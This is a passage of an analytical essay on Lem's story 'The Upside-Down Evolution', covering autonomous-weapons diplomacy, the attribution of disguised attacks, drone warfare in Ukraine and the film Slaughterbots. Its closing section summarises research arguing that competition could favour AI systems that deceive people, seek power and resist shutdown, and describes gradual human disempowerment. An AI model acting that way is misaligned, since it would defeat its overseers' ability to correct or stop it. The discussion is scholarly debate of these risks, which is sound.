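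Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on the last night, the text called for "an instrument" instead of a protocol, but still one with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to those words and to "negotiate". An hour and a half later, the prohibitions had been removed and the countries would only "elaborate" the instrument, without having settled whether it would be binding.

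The UN talks produced no treaty because a few powerful countries didn't want one and the rules gave each of them a veto. More time wouldn't have changed that, and in Løvold's account Russia's delegates said they had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Brazil's ambassador said afterwards, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The remark fits Lem's story, but it doesn't fully explain why the talks produced no treaty at all, rather than an obsolete one.

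Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one outside this convention. Sauer notes that supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions did so when the convention failed them, and got treaties in 1997 and 2008. The biggest military powers stayed out of both. In 2025 five countries that border Russia, including Finland and Poland, gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty. They said they needed the mines for defence, which reflects the fear Lem describes.

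### Attacks that look like weather

A treaty also needs someone to notice when a country breaks it, and in the story nobody can. Lem's point about disguised attacks is easiest to see with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that an enemy steered a hurricane onto its coast, and then its scientists examine the storm. Let *p* be the probability of their findings if the storm was sabotage and *q* the probability if it was natural. The chance of sabotage is now

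0.1*p* / (0.1*p* + 0.9*q*)

If sabotage imitates nature perfectly, *p* equals *q*, so they cancel out and the probability of sabotage stays at 10%, however many scientists work on the case. If the findings were nine times as likely under sabotage as under natural causes, that probability would rise to 50%.

This makes deterrence very difficult. If there is only a 10% chance that a disaster was sabotage, a cautious government won't retaliate, so attackers go unpunished. Retaliating after every disaster might deter sabotage a little, because each attack would bring one more reprisal. But nine in ten reprisals would be for disasters nobody caused, and the countries hit would have good reason to strike back. With several possible enemies, the government also wouldn't know which one to hit.

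The staged disasters in Lem's story make matters worse because even clear signs of sabotage don't reveal who was responsible. The signs fit a frame-up as well as an attack.

Attacks are hard to disguise perfectly as natural disasters, though, because they add to the total number of disasters. If a coast that usually gets two severe hurricanes in a decade gets ten, its government can be fairly sure that something has changed, even if it can't tell which storms were attacks. To avoid being detected this way, an attacker would have to do very little extra damage. Lem weakens this check by setting the story in a world so polluted that nobody can say what a normal decade looks like.

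Two real cases from just before Lem wrote the story show how difficult attribution can be. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying a poison, "yellow rain", for attacks on villages in Southeast Asia. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues argued that the yellow spots were bee droppings, and the two sides never settled the matter. In 1979 anthrax had killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed bad meat. Meselson's team later mapped where the victims had been and found most of them in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory, a pattern that tainted meat could not explain. The release was an accident rather than an attack, but the answer took 15 years, which is too long for a government deciding whether to retaliate.

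### How people lose command

People in Lem's story hand over one job after another to machines, usually for reasons that make sense at the time. The machines never rebel, and as far as the reader can tell they don't want anything. They replace the soldiers first, then the officers, since microarmies are too complex to lead. Some officers join a terrorist underground, and governments crush it with tiny police robots modelled on a cockroach whose hairs detect the slightest movement of air. Machines then take over weapon design as well.

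Politicians are the last to lose command, and they hardly notice. They already rely on expert advisers, who contradict one another, so they bring in computers. The computers select and process the data, though the politicians believe they are drawing their own conclusions from it. Eventually the parties decide that the advisers are needless middlemen. Each party gets a main computer and campaigns on having the best one. When two computers disagree, the government officially decides, but in practice it asks a third computer.

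Complexity is the weaker part of this argument. A general who can't follow what a microarmy is doing could still order it to stop, just as governments set taxes although nobody fully understands a national economy. Lem also needs competition, which gives the general a reason not to stop the microarmy if pausing for human judgement would lose the battle.

American officials have worried about the same thing. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, said the United States would not let machines decide to kill. But in remarks Sauer quotes, he added that the country might face "a competitor who is more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are". This is the same reasoning as "If we don't do it, they will", applied to command instead of hardware.

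Altmann and Sauer, who belong to a group of experts campaigning for a ban on autonomous weapons, make the fullest case that this race for speed is dangerous. They expect autonomy to spread far more readily than nuclear weapons did, because it is mostly software and therefore easy to copy or steal. They worry most about a crisis in which two swarms face each other at close range. Each swarm would have to react to signs of attack within a fraction of a second, and might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame. Nobody could have tested the two programs against each other beforehand, because neither side would share its own.

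Altmann and Sauer take their examples of what can go wrong from business. In 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other on Amazon until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, high-speed trading helped send American share prices plunging, until automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. Stock exchanges can install circuit breakers because they have authority over everyone who trades there, but nobody has that authority over two armies. In the Cold War, people had to stop the escalation themselves. Both superpowers had false alarms of nuclear attack, and each time someone used the 10 to 30 minutes of a missile's flight, or the hours a bomber would need, to check again. Altmann and Sauer conclude that "some remainder of human slowness is a good thing".

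Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that slow and frightened humans also do great harm. A machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can hold its fire until it has confirmed its target. According to Issues in Science and Technology, American and British delegates have argued in Geneva that automatic target identification could be more accurate and so reduce the risk to civilians. Russell answers that this assumes armies will use the new weapons as sparingly as they use piloted drones. If the weapons are cheap and anyone can launch thousands of them, more civilians could die even if each machine makes fewer mistakes.

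Autonomy could also improve stability. Kallenborn, in *Swords and Shields*, suggests that it may favour defenders, whose weapons can be cheaper because they don't have to travel. Defenders also know the ground and can prepare it to confuse an attacker's sensors. But a war that risks fewer of one's own soldiers is easier to start, and Kallenborn considers the overall effect on stability unclear.

Events since 2017 have supported the warning about proliferation better than the one about runaway escalation. Campaigners say that armed drones have already struck targets on their own in a few conflicts, though ABC News adds that nobody has yet widely used them this way. The cheap drones in Ukraine have so far done more to hold the front in place than to break it, which fits Kallenborn's point about defence, but most still have a human pilot. No two armies are known to have faced each other with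 fully autonomous swarms in a crisis, so the comparison with the flash crash is still untested.

Many governments and campaigners at the UN talks want people to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Sauer explains that the word "meaningful" excludes someone who mindlessly presses a button whenever a machine prompts them. An operator needs enough information and time to be able to say no. The politicians in Lem's story would meet the standard if it required only that a human make the final decision, because they still sign everything. But all their information comes from the computers.

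## Who has cited the story, and does it support what they say?

Readers have treated "The Upside-Down Evolution" as a lesson in probability, an early theory of swarms and a forecast of drone warfare. The text gives most of them some support. The claim that Lem forecast drone warfare is the boldest and one of the weakest, because his war has little in common with the one in Ukraine besides cheap, deadly machines.

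### Reviewers, bloggers and Lem himself

In the New York Times review *Attack of the Killer Synsects*, Jonas (1986) told readers they would need some grasp of probability and statistics to see why synsects make better weapons than supercomputers and superbombs. The story supports half of this claim. Lem blames chance for the failure of the big weapons and cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, though its effect is far too small to decide a contest timed in billionths of a second. But he never makes the matching argument for synsects, that losses average out across a very large number of cheap units. He argues for them using the examples of the dinosaurs and the wasp, so Jonas makes the story's reasoning look more unified than it is.

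Lem later took some credit for foresight in a comment on *Summa technologiae* published on Lem.pl. He wrote that he had imagined technology moving from large objects such as cars, tanks and planes to miniature devices, including weapons, built from individual atoms. He added that a later forecast of his had led to "ingenious sand", which he said scientists now call smart dust. He doesn't name that forecast, though the synsects would fit. Engineers at Berkeley popularised the term "smart dust" in the late 1990s for tiny wireless sensors, so smart dust resembles the synsects more in size than in purpose. The physicist Richard Feynman had proposed building things atom by atom in a 1959 lecture, four years before Lem wrote *Summa*.

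Lem himself said he had described what could happen, not what would, and admitted he had been wrong to expect artificial intelligence soon.

*Stanislaw Lem foresaw drones*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, offers no argument beyond its headline. It reprints battlefield passages about synsects, self-assembling weapons and helpless soldiers, but leaves out the later part of the story, in which nobody can tell an attack from bad weather.

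A contributor to the forum Secret Projects came closer to that part, writing that in Lem "cybernetics doesn't create individual superweapons, but rather a landscape of war". The text supports this, as it is at least as much about living in such a world as about the machines. By the end, a nail in the wall or a laundry detergent can be an enemy agent, and governments need earthquake and weather experts for counter-espionage.

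*Synsects*, an entry in the encyclopedia of the shared science-fiction world Orion's Arm, credits Lem with the word and keeps his contrast between artificial instinct and artificial intelligence. But its synsects are slightly sentient and some can be partly alive, whereas Lem's are neither sentient nor alive.

### Scholars of swarms

The literary scholar Eva Horn, in *Das Leben ein Schwarm* ("Life, a Swarm"), reads the story much more closely and uses it to explain Lem's *The Invincible*, in which a huge, supposedly unbeatable spaceship cannot defeat a swarm of small metal machines. She argues that Cold War weapons were big, complicated, expensive and centrally commanded, and that Lem tried to imagine weapons that were none of these things. This seems right, and Lem says it almost outright in the 1983 text.

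Horn also argues that Lem anticipated swarm intelligence, a field of computing that began in the late 1980s. In one of its standard methods, simulated ants look for the shortest route through a set of points. Each ant chooses its next point partly at random, favouring nearby points and paths where earlier ants left a strong scent. The scent slowly evaporates everywhere, but short routes collect more of it, so after many rounds most ants follow a good route that no single ant worked out. Horn's example has 15 points, which allow more than 43 billion round trips.

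Lem's microarmies only partly match the textbook definition Horn quotes, in which swarm intelligence replaces "control, preprogramming, and centralization". Lem removes central control, but he describes the autonomous army's behaviour as preprogrammed, and his telotropic army assembles into a preprogrammed whole. His comparison of a microarmy to an ecosystem that nobody could fully understand comes closer to what swarm researchers mean.

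The telotropic army is a better match for swarming as a military tactic. Horn cites a definition from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which units converge on a target from several directions, attack and scatter again. Lem's particles converge, but he doesn't say that they scatter afterwards. Horn points out that the tactic is ancient and finds it in the campaigns of Alexander the Great and the Mongols.

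Two of her judgements are less convincing. Around 2009, Horn wrote that events had proved Lem right to mock artificial intelligence, because researchers were turning to swarms and artificial life instead. Large language models have since succeeded, so that judgement no longer holds. She also calls Lem's idea of evolution old-fashioned because it relies on slow, continuous selection and leaves out sudden change. That criticism is fair for *The Invincible*, but the 1983 story centres on a sudden change, a meteorite that wipes out the dinosaurs and lets small mammals branch into many new species.

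Recent work on autonomous weapons mostly seems not to cite the story. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) discusses weapons modelled on insects at length but never mentions Lem. *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis, 2025) is an edited volume on how fact and fiction mix in this field. Its index lists the *Terminator* films and *R.U.R.*, the 1920 Czech play that introduced the word "robot", but not Lem. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, a paper on catastrophic risk, cites Lem's *The Invincible* instead, as early fiction about the danger of small drones. The 1983 story suits that purpose better, because in it people build the swarm as a weapon.

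These few works can't show that scholars in general ignore the story. They do fit Zebrowski's remark that AI ethicists rarely cite Lem.

### Did Lem foresee drone warfare?

Both armies in Ukraine use enormous numbers of small, cheap armed drones, and Lem was right that such machines would threaten tanks and aircraft costing thousands of times more. On closer inspection, though, the drones and the way people use them are less like what Lem described.

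The attack drones used in Ukraine are much bigger than synsects. A typical one has four propellers, each about 18 to 25 centimetres across. Britain and Norway have sent Ukraine the Black Hornet, a drone helicopter that fits in a hand and weighs about as much as a few coins, but it is unarmed and used only for scouting.

Most of the drones also have pilots. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked airbases across Russia with 117 drones, each with its own skilled operator. The filmmaker and writer Charles Ferguson cites reports that Russian defences stopped about half of them, mainly by jamming the radio links. He argues that Ukraine could have sent a thousand if the drones had been autonomous. Lem makes his synsects autonomous for much the same reason.

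Ferguson thought the processors for this were still too expensive, at up to $50,000 each. That price is for the most powerful chips, though, and drones that cost about $500 can already steer themselves over the last stretch of their flight. Longreads, summarising a report by the journalist Sarah Scoles, describes drones in Ukraine that can target people autonomously but still have a human directing them. The Ukrainian company Saker, however, announced in 2023 that its drones had attacked without human oversight.

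Hälterlein reserves the word "swarm" for machines that coordinate among themselves, which rules out 117 drones with 117 pilots. In a 2016 American test, 103 small Perdix drones did coordinate this way. They decided together when they had finished a task, and when some dropped out, the rest rearranged themselves to cover the gap. Lem's synthetic locusts fill the hole left by a bomb in much the same way. In 2021 Israel used a swarm in Gaza to search for targets and pass on information.

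Ukraine has begun to use drone swarms in combat on a small scale. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with about three drones. Soldiers choose the target area, and the drones coordinate with each other to determine when each will strike. Lem's microarmy would have vastly more units and would choose its targets without soldiers.

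Armies have good reason to keep people involved, because a slight change in the rules each machine follows can change how a whole swarm behaves in ways that designers can't fully predict. Hälterlein describes how American planners have responded by giving the swarm a mission and leaving the details to it, while a human supervises and can intervene. DARPA, the US military research agency, aimed to let small infantry units direct up to 250 robots this way in its OFFSET programme, using a playbook of tactics that both people and machines could interpret. In Lem's story the generals retire, so he may have underestimated how much effort armies would put into staying in charge.

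He also underestimated the defenders. In the 1983 story, almost nothing works against synsects once they arrive. In Ukraine, according to Ferguson, a new drone is useful for only two to six months before the other side counters it. Jamming led to drones that hop between frequencies, then to jammers covering many frequencies, then to drones that hunt the jammers. Jamming doesn't work on drones controlled through fibre-optic cable, but the other side can follow the cable back and kill the pilot. Lem foresaw continual redesign, but not that it would so often restore some balance between attack and defence.

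The biggest difference so far is that governments still send soldiers to the battlefield, whereas Lem's soldiers have left it. Ferguson reports that drones cause over 70% of casualties on both sides, yet Russian troops keep attacking, often on foot or on motorcycles because armoured vehicles are such easy targets. Some events are closer to Lem's story. In July 2025, for example, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using only flying drones and ground robots.

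The June 2025 attack only partly matches the secrecy in Lem's story. Ukraine hid the drones in wooden cabins on lorries but claimed the operation the same day. The unidentified drones that closed Copenhagen airport for several hours that September are a better parallel. Danish authorities suspected a capable operator but could not say who it was, and later reports of drones elsewhere in Europe included some false alarms. This uncertainty is much closer to the story than the trench fighting in Ukraine is, but unlike the story's weapons, the drones were not mistaken for weather.

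### *Slaughterbots* and the use of fiction

The best-known fictional weapon similar to the synsect is probably the drone in *Slaughterbots*, a short film that Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, released in 2017. In the film, a company boss presents drones weighing about 100 grams that recognise a face, fly to the person's head and set off a small explosive. He boasts that $25 million buys enough of them to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use them against politicians and students. More than two million people watched the film within days.

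Both *Slaughterbots* and Lem's story show small, cheap machines that make big weapons look obsolete. But the drones in *Slaughterbots* target individuals, for example by using their social media profiles, and viewers can see exactly what killed them. Lem's synsects usually work in large numbers, and in the later part of the story their victims may never learn that a weapon was involved.

The film drew criticism from Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons at the Washington think tank CNAS. In an article that CNAS (2017) republished in part, he called it "very much science fiction". Mind Matters (2018) reports that Scharre accepted that the technology existed but disputed four other assumptions:

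- governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction
- no effective defence would exist
- governments could not keep such weapons from terrorists
- terrorists could organise large, coordinated attacks

Russell and his colleagues replied point by point. In a response that CNAS (2018) also republished in part, Scharre then wrote that the two sides agreed about what was technically possible. They disagreed about how governments and other institutions would react.

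The war in Ukraine has since provided some evidence for each side of the argument. Governments now build small armed drones by the million, although mainly to fight armies. Defences such as jamming work, but jamming does not stop drones that need no radio link. The war has not tested the claims about terrorists.

Other critics object to relying on fiction at all. Project Ploughshares' *The ‘Black Mirror’ spectre and autonomous weapons* quotes the physicist Mark Gubrud, who warns that science fiction about war encourages people to think its ideas are grounded in science. Lem's story is open to this objection because its historian's tone makes weather-controlling insects sound as well established as the space shuttle.

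Weber (2023), in *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence*, agrees that films can mislead but defends *Slaughterbots*. She blames Hollywood for making people ask whether a machine will wake up and hate humanity. Russell and his colleagues had met defence officials who dismissed the danger of autonomous weapons because their experts thought the "Skynet thing", the machine revolt in the *Terminator* films, was unlikely. The machines in *Slaughterbots* have no goals of their own and kill whomever their users tell them to. The film makes it easy to see how people can lose control of a weapon that works perfectly.

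Lem's story does well by Weber's standard. Its synsects have no minds and never rebel, and the trouble comes from governments that keep building them. Gubrud's worry about the science still applies, but the story is unlikely to make readers fear a machine rebellion like Skynet's.

Both sides may overrate how much fiction affects public opinion. The political science site Good Authority describes survey research which found that killer-robot fiction had no significant effect on Americans in general, but a strong effect on science-fiction fans. Most people who opposed such weapons gave moral or practical reasons. The survey can't show whether a film might sway the few diplomats and officials who write the rules.

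### Parallels in arguments about AI risk

Zebrowski's essay on artificial instinct is the clearest case of a writer using the story in a debate about AI. She uses it to question the goal of copying human minds, not to argue that AI will take over. Two later arguments about AI risk resemble parts of the story, but nothing suggests that Lem influenced either.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition will shape AI systems much as evolution shapes animals. Natural selection needs variation, some way to pass traits on, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI meets all three because developers build many systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that do well. Companies and armies that let AI act freely may beat those that don't. Hendrycks expects this competition to favour systems that deceive people,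 gain power and resist being switched off.

Selection can work quickly. If a variant starts as 1% of all systems and developers copy it 10% more than its rivals in each round, it makes up about 54% of the total after 50 rounds. But the calculation is the same whether the variant is deceitful or unusually obedient, so which kind spreads depends on the traits competition rewards.

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich press this point in their reply, *The Selfish Machine* (2024). They compare AI development to dog breeding, in which people chose the tamer animals, and argue that even ruthless companies will want obedient products. Hendrycks could answer that customers can select only for obedience they can check, so a system that merely appears obedient would pass. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI could become very dangerous if it "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

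Lem's microdesigners fall somewhere between selective breeding and natural selection. No human does the selecting, but combat tests still reward weapons that beat the enemy, and in the 1983 story the synsects never turn on their own side. The story therefore illustrates how humans could lose control of selection, but not Hendrycks's conclusion that the products would be selfish. Lem's *Peace on Earth* is a closer match, because in it weapons left alone on the Moon evolve into dust that nobody ordered.

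The 1983 story has more in common with *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if no AI ever seizes power. Governments look after citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and companies need people as employees and customers. Rulers also have to be more careful when their soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI and machines replace people in these roles, voters may keep their formal rights but lose much of the leverage behind them.

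Lem makes the same connection in passing. His narrator says that once people no longer counted as a political or military force, "there was no point in winning them over with propaganda". Elections continue, but the winning party may appoint its computer as a minister without portfolio. The programmers now matter most, so the state makes them swear an oath of loyalty, but the oath doesn't work very well. Politicians have become "the mouthpieces of their computers", although no computer wants power.

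One objection to Kulveit and his colleagues is that people could use their remaining votes and property to stop the process, especially if honest AI advisers warned them. The researchers reply that competition would punish any country or company that held back alone. Oil states offer a partial comparison, since their governments need their citizens less, and many of them are autocratic. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the need that helped create them, at least for some decades. In Lem's story the institutions also survive, but the people in them no longer decide anything.
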